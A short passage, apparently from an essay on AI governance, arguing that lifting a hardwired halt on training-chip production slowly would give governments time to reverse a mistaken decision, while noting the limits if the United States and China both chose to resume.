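Lifting a halt slowly would also help. After a hardwired pause, factories would need time to produce training chips again, and governments could use that time to reverse the decision to resume if new evidence showed it was a mistake. If the decision was right, the delay would postpone the benefits of AI by a few years. But the delay would do little if the United States and China were both determined to resume, since they could ignore the experts, rebuild the factories together and use any training chips they had left in the meantime.
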